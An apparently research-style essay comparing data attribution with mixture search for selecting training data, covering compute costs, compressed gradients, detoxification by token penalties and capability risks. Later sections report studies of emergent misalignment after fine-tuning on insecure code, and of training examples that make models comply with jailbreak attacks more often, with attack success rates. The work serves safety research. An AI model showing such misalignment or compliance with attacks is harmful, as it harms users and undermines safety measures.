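This comparison assumes that a 125-million-parameter model can choose data for a model 256 times its size. DsDM's scores worked for a target about ten times as large as the scoring models, and nobody seems to have tested much larger ratios. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential passages were very different for a small model and a large one, so a small model might favour the wrong documents. If the scoring models had to be a tenth of the target's size, the figure in the last row would be 63%, and it would not fall for larger targets. Mixture proxies also have to predict what suits a much larger model, but even if they were ten times as large, the search would use only 0.04% of that run's compute.

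### Reusing the scores

A developer can spread the compute used for discovery over several training runs. On the C4 figures, DsDM's total compute savings would cover the compute used for discovery by the fifth 1.3-billion-parameter model, if each of the five gained as much as the first.

Changing the target tasks takes hardly any extra compute. Most of DsDM's compute goes to gradients for the pool, which don't depend on the target tasks. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a developer can store these gradients in compressed form and compute new scores from the gradients of the new target examples. They used about 30,000 target examples, compared with 217 million sequences in the pool.

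Mixture searches can also be reused for new targets. A developer can save the proxy models, measure their loss on a new target and fit a new regression without training more models. When documents are added to a domain, the domain's share may not need to change much, but attribution requires scoring every new document.

Some attribution methods, such as MATES, score documents again as the model learns, so they gain little from stored scores. Zhang and colleagues found that scores also do not always transfer to a different family of models.

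### Compressed gradients

Storing gradients for a large pool takes a lot of space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by compressing each document's gradient twice. It first shrinks each layer's gradient matrix by multiplying it by a random matrix on each side, as the earlier methods LoGRA and TrackStar do. It then approximates the smaller matrix as the product of a column and a row, so a 32 × 32 matrix takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. LoRIF also simplifies the curvature matrix in the influence function by keeping only its most important directions.

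For Olmo 3 7B and its fine-tuning data, LoRIF used 81 gibibytes of storage, compared with 1,639 for LoGRA, and answered 1,000 queries in 36 seconds instead of 782. Li and colleagues judged the scores by training for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measuring how much the probability of the target text rose. It rose by 0.50 percentage points with LoRIF and 0.55 with LoGRA. When they used some of the saved space to store larger gradients, the rise with LoRIF reached 0.99 points, still with less than half of LoGRA's storage. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, the rise was 0.39 points with LoRIF and 0.18 with LoGRA.

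Compression loses some accuracy. On GPT-2, EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.39, compared with 0.34 for the best version of LoRIF, 0.31 for LoGRA and 0.26 for TrackStar. But EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer 487 queries because it recomputed the training gradients, while that version of LoRIF took under five minutes.

These savings matter most to someone who asks many questions about the same data, such as an auditor. A developer choosing pretraining data for a single target needs only one score per document, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still computes a gradient for every example. It therefore does little to reduce the attribution figures in the table above, though it would make the gradients easier to store for reuse. One model's gradients for C4 would take about 17 terabytes with a compact version of LoRIF, compared with about 140 for LoGRA at similar accuracy,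 based on the storage per example that Li and colleagues report for GPT-2.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified LoRIF and shortened the gradient computation by running the backward pass through only the last four blocks of the network. The forward pass still runs through the whole network, so by the six-operation rule this can save at most two thirds of the operations, though it also frees memory for larger batches. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The result shows that scoring a full fine-tuning set is practical, but not that it saves compute overall, because their aim was to remove examples that weaken a model's safety.

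Better software also speeds up scoring. With the dattri-LLM library, Liu and colleagues scored examples 3.2 times as fast, on average, as with the fastest competing library. dattri-LLM performs each gradient operation with whichever of two exact methods takes less compute, so the speedup doesn't come from a rougher approximation. The team ran it on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs, though each speed test covered only 512 sequences.

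### Training a small model to predict the scores

A developer can avoid computing most gradients by scoring a sample of documents and training a small model to predict the scores of the rest. In Influcoder, Kachler and colleagues measured how well the gradients of training examples matched those of target examples in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They then trained a 68-million-parameter encoder, which turns each text into a vector, so that the similarity between two texts' vectors would predict how well their gradients matched.

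The encoder scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGRA did with the 4-billion-parameter model. After training on 300 examples, it reproduced the large model's ranking better than gradients from smaller Qwen models did. Setup took computation, so the encoder saved time overall only after about 7,000 examples compared with LESS on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, or 25,000 compared with LoGRA.

This could save a lot of compute on a pretraining pool. Computing gradients from a 4-billion-parameter model for all of C4 would take 5.3 × 10²¹ operations. Computing them for a random 1% would take 5.3 × 10¹⁹, and running a 68-million-parameter encoder over the whole pool would add 3 × 10¹⁹. The total is about half the compute of one scoring pass with DsDM's 125-million-parameter model, though the scores would come from a model 32 times as large. Using the larger model could avoid the problem of small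 scoring models favouring the wrong documents.

Which method gives more depends on how accurate the encoder's predictions remain across a varied web crawl. Kachler and colleagues found the encoder much less accurate on data unlike its training examples, and they suspect that the behaviour of very large models may be too complex for a small encoder to predict. Training the encoder on a random sample of the pool would reduce the first problem but could miss rare kinds of documents. Kachler and colleagues found that the encoder nearly matched LESS at finding toxic examples and the sources of facts, but they did not test whether it selects good training data.

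The encoder also learns to reproduce the gradient scores, including their errors. AirRep, a related method, trains its encoder on the measured losses of thousands of small language models, much as RegMix fits a regression to the losses of its proxy models. This avoids the assumptions behind influence functions, but a developer has to train all those models.

### Equal-compute experiments

Most papers give each selection method the same amount of training data and leave out the compute spent on choosing it. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted both. They fine-tuned more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on subsets of a pool of about 100 million tokens of instructions and responses. They compared random selection with four methods:

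- BM25, which matches words
- a small embedding model, which compares meanings
- perplexity under a 7-billion-parameter model
- LESS, with gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model

The table divides the compute they report for scoring by the compute needed to train each model once on the whole pool.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter target | 13-billion-parameter target | 70-billion-parameter target |
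| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Embedding model | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 33% | 17% | 3% |
| LESS | 176% | 94% | 16% |

When Yin and Rush counted only training compute, LESS consistently did best. When they also counted scoring, BM25 and the embedding model did better than LESS at 7 and 13 billion parameters. This is unsurprising for the smallest model, since training on the whole pool takes less compute than scoring it with LESS. LESS and perplexity first outperformed BM25 and the embedding model at 70 billion parameters, once the subset exceeded about 5% of the pool. For that model, scoring with LESS and training on 5% of the pool took as much compute as scoring with BM25 and training on about 21%.

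Yin and Rush fitted curves to the results and estimated that perplexity becomes worthwhile when the target model is 5 times as large as the scoring model, and gradients when it is 10 times as large. These thresholds are rough because the study had no target models between 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the curves assume that every method reaches the same performance after training on the whole pool. If LESS is generally as weak as in the tests by Jiao and colleagues, no target model would be large enough to justify the compute for gradients.

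The study also measured the effect of reusing the same gradients for several 7-billion-parameter models, each for a different task. LESS matched the best methods with 10 tasks and beat them with 20.

The thresholds don't carry over directly to pretraining. Yin and Rush used a scoring model that had already been trained, whereas DsDM had to train its own. Yin and Rush also selected data for one task at a time and did not include a tuned mixture.

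*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) describes a method that searches for the subset, of any size, that gives the lowest validation loss after a fixed number of training steps. Fixing the number of steps makes sense because the best subset depends on the length of the run, as the BETR experiments also found. But the limit doesn't cover the compute spent on finding the subset, so the paper addresses a different question from Yin and Rush, who count that compute.

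Newer work on making attribution more efficient mostly compares storage, speed and the accuracy of the scores. It shows that scoring can use less compute, but not whether gradient methods would now beat BM25 on smaller models. No pretraining study appears to compare attribution with a mixture search at equal total compute.

### Charging both sides for discovery

To be fair, such a study would have to count the same kinds of work for both methods. Attribution requires models for scoring, gradients for the pool, and trial runs to choose the target and the fraction of documents to keep. Mixture tuning requires proxy models, trial runs, and domain labels, and the labels are easy to overlook.

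If, for example, the two classifiers that Wettig and colleagues used to label their corpus had 100 million parameters each, the labelling took about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly half as many as the final training run. Here the mixture search, like attribution, needs more compute as the pool grows. Leaving out the compute used for labelling would make mixture tuning look more efficient than it is, just as leaving out the compute used to produce stored gradients would for attribution.

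It is less clear how to count research that later developers don't have to repeat. Liu and colleagues chose web text as RegMix's target using results from 64 models with 1 billion parameters each. By their count, these models together took about 3,000 times as much compute as the proxies. Another developer can use that finding without retraining the models, unless the corpus or the benchmarks are very different. Engstrom and colleagues did not try to find the smallest number of scoring models that would work, so a later developer might need less compute than they did. A fair comparison would leave out one-off research and count only the compute each method needs for a new corpus.

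The mixture search should also get as much compute as attribution. The compute DsDM uses for discovery could train about 1,700 proxies of the size used in Olmix. At roughly three proxies per domain, that is enough for more than 500 domains, and LinMix did much better on HellaSwag with 288 domains than with 24. A study that compares DsDM with a 24-topic mixture would therefore give attribution more than 20 times as much compute for discovery, and some of attribution's lead might disappear if the developer used the difference for a finer mixture or a longer training run.

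## What can attribution reveal that a mixture search cannot?

A mixture search can show that philosophy papers help a model, but not what about them helps. Attribution scores individual passages, so a researcher can read the highest-scoring ones and form a theory of why they matter. This could make attribution worthwhile even where it raises benchmark scores no more than a tuned mixture does. The best evidence comes from safety research, where the cause of a problem may be a few words in an ordinary web page or a set of harmless-looking maths answers.

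### From rankings to rules

Matlin and colleagues think developers should use attribution to find useful properties of data, with document rankings as a step towards this. A developer can use a ranking of C4 to decide which of its sequences to keep, but not to select data from next year's crawl. Suppose the top documents for arithmetic all contain worked solutions. If the solutions caused the high scores, the developer can train a small classifier to recognize them and apply it to any later corpus without computing another gradient.

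But the top documents might also all come from one tutoring website, whose pages help for some other reason. A rule that keeps worked solutions and a rule that keeps the website would select the same documents from this corpus but very different ones from another corpus. Matlin and colleagues therefore treat any readable pattern as a hypothesis that the developer has to test by changing the data, though even a successful change doesn't prove that the explanation was right.

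Their claim that a ranking serves only the training run it came from is a little too strong, because in two of the experiments below, scores from one small model also worked for other models trained on the same data. A developer can even extend a ranking to new text without explaining it, by training an encoder such as Influcoder to predict the scores. The advantage of an explanation is that people can check it and guess where it will stop working.

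### Past contribution and future value

An example that helped a model a lot earlier in training may no longer help it. Addition drills may account for most of a model's ability to add, but once the model can add, more drills teach it little. A page of algebra might be useless at the start of training and become valuable once the model has learned arithmetic. Giving the most weight to the most influential past examples is therefore a poor rule.

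Matlin and colleagues define the quantity a developer needs as

$$\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t),$$

the change in a metric $f$ that results from a change $a$ to the data. It depends on the model's current parameters $\theta_t$, the mixture $w$ and the remaining training budget $B_t$. An ordinary mixture search doesn't measure this either, because it trains every proxy from scratch. To find out what helps halfway through a run, a developer would have to start the proxies from a half-trained model.

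### A test at equal total compute

Matlin and colleagues haven't run the test they set for their own position, but they describe how it could work:

1. Train a model with 410 million or 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, and compute attribution scores at ten checkpoints.
2. Compare high-scoring and low-scoring text, propose a property that explains the difference, and turn it into a classifier or token filter.
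3. Use this classifier to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate pool of 20 billion, and train a new 1-billion-parameter model on them.
4. Give the same total compute to perplexity filters, quality classifiers, text similarity and mixture tuning. These methods can use whatever they save on discovery for more training or a more thorough mixture search.

The rule has to beat the best of these alternatives on unseen tasks that test the same ability. Accuracy on other tasks must not fall by more than about half a percentage point, and perplexity must not rise by more than about 1%. If the rule fails for two different abilities, they would accept that their position is wrong at that scale.

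This test sets a high bar for attribution. By the usual estimate, scoring 10 billion tokens at ten checkpoints takes as much compute as training the scoring model ten times. The alternatives would therefore get about eleven times the compute of the final run with a 1-billion-parameter scoring model, and about five times with a 410-million-parameter one. They couldn't use all of it well, since a pool of 20 billion tokens soon runs out of new text. Still, the test counts all the compute used to find a rule against one small run, even though developers can reuse the rule. A win would therefore be very convincing, but a loss wouldn't show that finding the rule wasn't worth the compute for a developer with many runs or one very large one.

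### Toxic tokens in ordinary documents

The position paper's main worked example is *IF-GUIDE*, a study of toxic text in which Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to score each training document by how much it raised the probability of toxic replies, then removed the top-scoring documents and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 13%.

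Many of the high-scoring documents were full of punctuation and common words like "the", which help a model predict any text, toxic or not. A single score for a long document can also hide a short insult in a harmless article. Coalson and colleagues dealt with both problems by scoring each token separately and subtracting its influence on harmless replies. In the notation used earlier, the score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

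$$s_{ij} = \big(\nabla L_{\text{toxic}} - \nabla L_{\text{harmless}}\big)^{\top}(G + \delta I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{ij}.$$

A token's score is high if training on it improves prediction of toxic replies more than harmless ones. Summing these scores to get a document's score hid the useful differences between tokens.

They kept the top 1% of tokens as candidates, gave priority to documents with many of them, and included one neighbouring token on each side. They stopped when they had selected 2% of the corpus. If $T_i$ is the set of selected tokens in document $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, the training loss on the document becomes

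$$-\sum_{j \notin T_i}\log p_{ij} + \sum_{j \in T_i}\log p_{ij}.$$

The model still learns to predict the ordinary tokens but learns to avoid the selected ones. Coalson and colleagues tested this on four models with up to about 1 billion parameters, generating 25 replies to each prompt. The average toxicity score of the most toxic reply fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic reply fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4.

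No choice of domain weights could do this, because a weight can't be negative and applies equally to everything in the domain. Even if every document were its own domain, an insult and the article around it would get the same weight.

The method did more damage to the larger models' fluency. Perplexity rose by 4% for the 160-million-parameter model, but by 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama 3.2 1B. The larger models' increases were about as bad as the 21% rise from deleting half of the documents, while ordinary filters barely changed perplexity. Coalson and colleagues think the larger models did worse because they had too little training data, but they didn't test this.

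### What a token classifier might do

Coalson and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on a 410-million-parameter model, and the results suggest that attribution accounts for only part of the reduction in toxicity. The classifier in the table is Detoxify, an existing model that rates how toxic a text is.

| Change to training | Toxicity score of the worst reply | Prompts with a toxic reply | Perplexity |
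| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.571 | 57.5% | 20.8 |
| Remove text that the classifier flags | 0.356 | 33.4% | 20.6 |
| Remove the tokens that IF-Guide selects | 0.301 | 26.3% | 20.8 |
| Penalize text that the classifier flags | 0.272 | 21.1% | 88.4 |
| Penalize the top tokens by plain EK-FAC score | 0.445 | 43.4% | 21.0 |
| Penalize the tokens that IF-Guide selects | 0.135 | 8.5% | 21.9 |

An ordinary classifier achieved about half of the total reduction in the toxicity score (0.215 of 0.436). Removing the tokens chosen by attribution lowered the score by only another 0.055. Most of the remaining improvement came from penalizing those tokens instead of removing them. The penalized tokens had to be selected precisely, because penalizing whole passages that the classifier flagged ruined the model's fluency. Plain influence scores weren't precise enough either.

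The experiment didn't compare attribution with a low-compute classifier that labels individual tokens, combined with the same penalty. Matlin and colleagues point to recent token classifiers by Rathi and Radford, and say it is unknown whether attribution would beat them once its compute is counted. The experiment also didn't produce a reusable rule. When Coalson and colleagues trained other models, they reused the same selected tokens from the same corpus, so they didn't test whether what they had learned about toxic text would apply to new documents.

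On average, the tokens selected with two different scoring models overlapped by only 45%, yet the selections worked about equally well. If quite different sets of tokens give similar results, a token classifier may well find a set that is good enough. It would probably also need less compute than the scoring models, the smallest of which took 7.5 hours on an H100 GPU to score the 1 billion tokens.

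### Data that cause misalignment

Toxic training text resembles the behaviour it causes, but the connection is less obvious in emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tried to find the examples responsible. They fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on four datasets of opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half of each dataset was ordinary and half was bad, such as dangerous medical advice or code with security holes. A language model then rated how "evil" or sycophantic the fine-tuned models' replies were, from 0 to 100.

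Their method measures an example's influence on a concept instead of on a particular reply. Let $a(x)$ be the model's internal activations on a test prompt $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in those activations that represents a trait such as "evil". The score of example $i$ is

$$-\nabla\big(v^{\top}a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i,$$

where the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. A high score means that training on the example should strengthen the trait.

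Kowal and colleagues also simplified this formula to derive two faster scores. Projection Difference measures how much the activations on the training answer differ, along $v$, from those on the model's own answer to the same question. Vector Filter measures only how far the activations on the training example point along $v$. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Vector Filter 57. The time for Concept Influence excludes computing the inverse Hessian.

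Removing the examples with the highest Concept Influence scores reduced misalignment more reliably than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. The scores also identified harmful examples within the code data. Fine-tuning on all of that data gave an "evil" score of only about 1, but fine-tuning on a small subset with high Concept Influence scores gave an "evil" score roughly ten times as high. In a mixture search with "code" as a single domain, the dataset would have looked almost harmless.

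The low-compute probes did well when the training data resembled the behaviour. They beat ordinary influence functions on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions. On mistaken answers to school mathematics, however, Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than influence functions. A wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't look evil, so a method that only measures how evil an example looks has little signal to detect.

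Vector Filter, the probe that needs the least compute, was the best method on ordinary fine-tuning data. Kowal and colleagues used OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on all the English examples raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The safety gain is small on a 100-point scale, but Vector Filter required no gradients.

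To look for an explanation, they also grouped training examples by concept and used the scores to find which groups had most influenced a reply that encouraged violent revenge. Ordinary influence functions identified legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence identified slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing data by the Concept Influence groups also changed the trait more. This is close to the kind of data property that Matlin and colleagues want, although nobody has tested it as a rule on a new dataset.

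### Harmless-looking examples that weaken safety

Reddy and colleagues, most of whom work at the data-curation company DatologyAI, applied gradient similarity to the same puzzle about insecure code. They took harmful answers that two misaligned models had given to questions unrelated to programming, and compared their gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model (chance is 50%). Gradient similarity therefore connects the harmful answers to the insecure code, but only weakly for the Qwen model.

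They then turned to Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset. They used a model with 600 million parameters to find the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of a set of unsafe replies, removed those examples, and fine-tuned three larger models on the rest. The table shows how often each model complied with a harmful request when an automated attack added an optimized string to it.

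| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Without the 20% that a language model judged least safe | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| Without the 20% closest to unsafe replies in gradient | 37% | 30% | 41% |

The second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, also succeeded least often against models trained on the filtered data. Their scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. The language-model judge, which looked for harmful content, made almost no difference.

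Some of the improvement may come from a change in the mixture. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three mathematics subsets, while the gradient method removed 7.9% of one and 19.4% of another. Reddy and colleagues compared their method with removing a random 20%, but not with removing random examples in the same proportions from each subset. That control would show how much a mixture search targeting safety could have achieved.

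### Knowing what to look for

A sceptic could say that developers don't need attribution to find any of these data, because they could define finer domains or build a classifier for the problem. A security scanner, for instance, would probably separate insecure from secure code better than a gradient-based method that is correct 60% of the time. Researchers also discovered emergent misalignment without attribution, by fine-tuning a model on one kind of data and testing the result, which is much closer to a mixture experiment.

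The usual argument for attribution is that a mixture search requires someone to know what to look for first. This argument is stronger when the harmful data look nothing like the harmful behaviour. A developer who wants a model to resist attacks can easily collect examples of unsafe replies, but those examples don't show which maths answers to remove. Clustering the corpus could also miss the feature that matters, just as Wettig and colleagues' clusters largely missed page formats. The argument is weaker for toxicity, because Coalson and colleagues chose the replies that defined their target with a toxicity classifier, which they could also have used to search the training data directly.

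Reddy and colleagues suggest some candidates for that feature. The examples they removed more often contained error messages from failed programs, arithmetic told as a story, or simple coding tasks with direct answers. They wonder whether direct answers teach a model to comply immediately, but stress that the patterns are only suggestive. One test they propose is to remove only the maths answers that contain Python error messages, fine-tune again, and see whether attacks succeed less often. If so, other developers could find the same data with a simple text search, or treat it as a domain and set its share to zero.

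## Does attribution give developers capability they would otherwise lack?

A method that helps safety researchers find harmful training data could also help developers build stronger models. A June 2024 report on the prospects for attribution raised this concern. It predicted that AI companies would benefit a good deal from efficient attribution, through better data selection, fewer false claims and smaller models. It also warned that faster capabilities research might increase large-scale risks from AI. The report suggested that attribution could eventually matter about as much to safety as mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. It estimated that efficient and accurate attribution for frontier models (the most capable models of their time) would take two to five years.

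### The forecast two years on

The forecast period, June 2026 to June 2029, has only just begun. Efficiency has improved roughly as the authors expected. In 2024 they considered compressed gradients practical for fine-tuning data, and Li and colleagues have since used them to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model. Nobody seems to have published comparable results for a frontier model's whole pretraining corpus. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) still calls attribution at that scale a challenge.

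Attribution accuracy has improved less, and Deng and colleagues found that it still falls with high learning rates and long training runs. The benefits for developers are also unproven at scale, since DsDM's 2× gain was measured only against random data.

The 2024 paper estimated that the most efficient method would take about as much compute as pretraining the model. That estimate is plausible if the model scores its own training data. An auditor explaining a particular model's behaviour may need that model's own gradients, but a developer choosing data can use a much smaller scoring model if both models benefit from similar documents. Attribution could therefore become practical for selecting pretraining data before it becomes practical for auditing frontier models, which would be the worse order for safety. Some safety work can also use small models, however. Reddy and colleagues used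 them to filter fine-tuning data for larger models.

### What developers disclose

Three technical reports describe how developers chose the pretraining data for recent models: the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, Poolside's Laguna XS.2, and Alibaba's Qwen3.

| | Olmo 3 | Laguna XS.2 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training tokens | 5.93 trillion | more than 30 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Mixture search | proxies with 30 million parameters, about five per domain | about 60 proxies with 0.5 billion parameters per search | "small proxy models", number and size not given |
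| Choice of documents | quality classifier within each web topic | ranking by a combination of quality ratings | labels for educational value, field, domain and safety |

*Olmo 3* describes three rounds of mixture tuning. The team first set the shares of the sources and of the 24 web topics, then the shares of the programming languages, and finally the shares of the academic PDF topics. They ran the first round on a different web corpus because their own wasn't finished, and assumed that the best topic shares would carry over. Influence scores couldn't be carried over this way because they apply to particular documents. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, the new topic shares improved the average score, and scores fell on only 13 of 54 tasks.

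The team then used the quality classifier to decide how often to repeat the documents in each web topic. If a topic's share goes up, the team has to repeat its good documents more often or accept worse ones.

For midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses higher-quality data, the team measured the effect of whole datasets directly. In the standard test, they continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. They ran 80 similar tests on 25 sources of mathematical text. In another case, they kept one type of synthetic text from Nvidia's Nemotron collection and rejected the other types, which did worse than natural text. Like attribution, these tests show how training data affects a model, but they do so for whole datasets instead of single documents and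 don't require influence scores. The reported gains for mathematics are relative to the model before the extra training, so they include some benefit from training for longer.

Poolside adopted mixture search more recently. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team chose the mixture by hand for Laguna M.1, a model with 226 billion parameters. They later concluded that they had repeated the best data too often and divided training badly among the sources. For XS.2, they trained proxy models on random variations of a hand-made mixture and fitted a separate regression for each group of abilities, such as coding or mathematics. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted results, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point.

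Poolside tested the resulting mixture by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens. Compared with the hand-made mixture, scores rose by 41% on GSM8K and by 43% and 39% on the programming benchmarks HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. The search had not used LiveCodeBench as a target. Scores on four commonsense and science benchmarks fell by 1% to 7%. The improvement is large, but Poolside chose targets that suit a coding model and compared the result with a mixture the team already thought was flawed.

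Each proxy trained on about 60 billion tokens, so a search took at most about 1.1 × 10²² operations, or 2% of the compute for XS.2's pretraining. The same compute would have been enough to score all of the roughly 27 trillion unique tokens in Poolside's pool once with a 67-million-parameter model. A company with enough compute for such a search therefore has enough for at least crude influence scores.

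Poolside combines a labelling model's ratings of properties such as educational value, information density and commercial bias into a "contribution score" for each web document. Despite its name, the score works as an ordinary document filter, not a measure of influence. The filter removes 25.8% of the web documents, and the sampler draws more heavily on those with higher scores.

The Qwen3 report is harder to interpret. Qwen (2025) labelled over 30 trillion tokens and contrasts its approach with DoReMi, DoGE and RegMix, which tune the shares of domains. The team writes that its method "optimizes the data mixture at the instance-level", using the labels and experiments on small proxy models. The team probably relied mainly on the labels and gave documents with the same labels the same weight, because no realistic number of proxy runs can measure the separate effects of billions of documents.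 If so, the method is a mixture search over very fine domains, similar to LinMix with its 288 combinations of topic and format, though the quoted phrase could also mean that the team estimated a value for every document. In the *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives the company no credit for disclosing its data-processing methods, because the description isn't specific enough.

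None of these three accounts describes choosing pretraining documents by influence. The work by Reddy and colleagues comes closer to industry practice, because most of them work at a data-curation company. But their published experiment used fine-tuning data and doesn't show how the company chooses data for its customers.

### Why silence proves little

Few developers describe their data in as much detail as the Olmo team. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assessed 13 companies and found that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects that companies disclosed least about. The 2025 index used different questions and a different list of companies from the previous year's, so the fall may overstate how much more secretive companies became.

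OpenAI's answers show how little a developer may disclose even when asked directly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI among the companies that submitted their own reports. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 model, the company describes its data processing as "rigorous filtering" and mentions removing personal information and harmful content. It got no points for transparency about its methods, their purposes or how it carries them out. OpenAI also didn't disclose which domains the data came from, though it must have trained o3 on some mixture. Its silence about influence scores is therefore little evidence of whether it uses them.

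The 2024 paper predicted that most companies that adopted attribution would keep it private, since good data curation is a competitive advantage. If half of all developers selected data by influence and one in five of those said so publicly, a developer that said nothing would still have a 44% chance of selecting data this way. Silence would be stronger evidence that a developer doesn't use influence if developers usually described their methods.

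### The argument that attribution adds little

The case for treating attribution research as fairly harmless has three steps:

1. A research tool speeds up capability work only to the extent that it improves on what developers can already do.
2. Developers already tune mixtures and filter documents.
3. These methods already provide most of what attribution gains over random data.

If all three are true, better attribution methods would give developers only a small advantage. One way to judge its size is to convert it into time. If a developer's training compute doubles every year, a marginal gain of 1.05× equals about 26 days of that growth, and a gain of 1.3× equals four and a half months. Many people would accept a delay or speedup of 26 days in return for better safety tools, but four and a half months is harder to dismiss.

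The disclosures broadly support the claim that developers already tune mixtures and filter documents, but Laguna M.1 shows that a company can train a very large model without a mixture search. Such a company could gain a lot from better data. It would probably start with the mixture, which also takes less and less compute to tune. *FastMix* (2026) reports a method that cuts the search from hundreds of GPU-hours to about one, though this figure comes from the method's own developers. The paper also mentions IDEAL, which uses influence functions to rebalance domains. Attribution used this way is a substitute for a mixture search, so it adds little for a developer that already runs one.

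The size of modern training runs further supports the argument. DsDM kept about 3% of its pool, but a developer with 27 trillion unique tokens and a run of over 30 trillion can't be nearly so selective. Poolside found that strict filtering, which works well for short runs, was a poor choice for long ones, and loosened its filters for XS.2 to keep more variety. In a run this long, influence scores would mainly help decide which documents to repeat. That could still be useful, but the gains from small experiments probably overstate how much they would help a long run.

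The weakest step in this argument is the claim that most of attribution's gain overlaps with that of existing methods. WebOrganizer's document filters, which don't estimate influence, kept roughly half of their gain after the mixture was tuned. In fine-tuning, DUET's influence scores added about four points to a tuned mixture, but nobody compared them with a filter. No pretraining experiment has tested the claim directly, so "most" is a guess based on related methods.

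Average gains could also hide an important exception. Someone who wants a model with a particular dangerous skill cares about gains in that skill, not the average, and influence scores can target any skill. This is why Matlin and colleagues worry about maps from training sources to abilities. But BETR can also select data for a target using only text similarity, so the question is again how much influence scores add.

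### Developers with fewer resources

Publishing an attribution method also helps developers without good data teams. Better data may matter more to them because they can't compensate with more compute. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) credits careful data curation rather than scale for the performance of its reasoning models, which have fewer than a billion parameters.

A small developer would gain little by scoring a whole corpus with gradients, since this can take more compute than training the model. But someone else could do the scoring and publish a small model that predicts the results. *BLISS* (2025) describes how to train such a scoring model without relying on any existing pretrained model. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of the scoring model and $\lambda_i(\phi)$ the weight it gives example $i$. In general terms, the problem is

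$$\min_{\phi}\ L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \lambda_i(\phi)\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The developer trains a proxy model on the weighted examples and adjusts the scoring model so that the proxy does better on the target. The scoring model then rates the whole dataset. The developer trains the main model on the top 20%, for 10,000 steps, for example, and can repeat the process as different data becomes useful to the model.

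Once trained, a scoring model like this is about as easy to use as an ordinary document filter. This weakens the overlap argument, because a small developer could use influence scores without having the compute to produce them, and a company that says it already uses filters might have trained those filters on influence scores. OpenAI's "rigorous filtering" would accurately describe either kind of filter.

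However, small developers can already get good data for free. The Olmo team released its pool of documents and its final training mixture, and anyone can download the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters. A published influence filter would give them new capability only if it beat these resources. In the short pretraining test by Jiao and colleagues, the best influence methods did about as well as an educational-value classifier. The risk from publishing therefore depends on future methods being clearly better than current ones.

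### Is attribution just as weak for safety?

The overlap argument may also weaken the case for using attribution in safety research. If influence scores are too noisy to improve a training corpus, they may be too noisy to find the data that make a model dangerous. The scores sometimes get the direction of an effect wrong, and they respond to incidental features such as style, which affects safety researchers as well as developers.

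Finding a few harmful examples is a different task from ranking a whole corpus, but which is easier depends on how rare the harmful examples are. The table shows what a method that flags 80% of harmful examples and 2% of harmless ones would find in three invented datasets. In the first, "harmful" means a wrongly labelled preference.

| Data | Examples | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share of flagged examples that are harmful |
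| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference data | 100,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 | 1,400 | 94% |
| Fine-tuning data | 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,980 | 29% |
| Pretraining corpus | 9.7 billion | 10,000 | 8,000 | 194 million | 0.004% |

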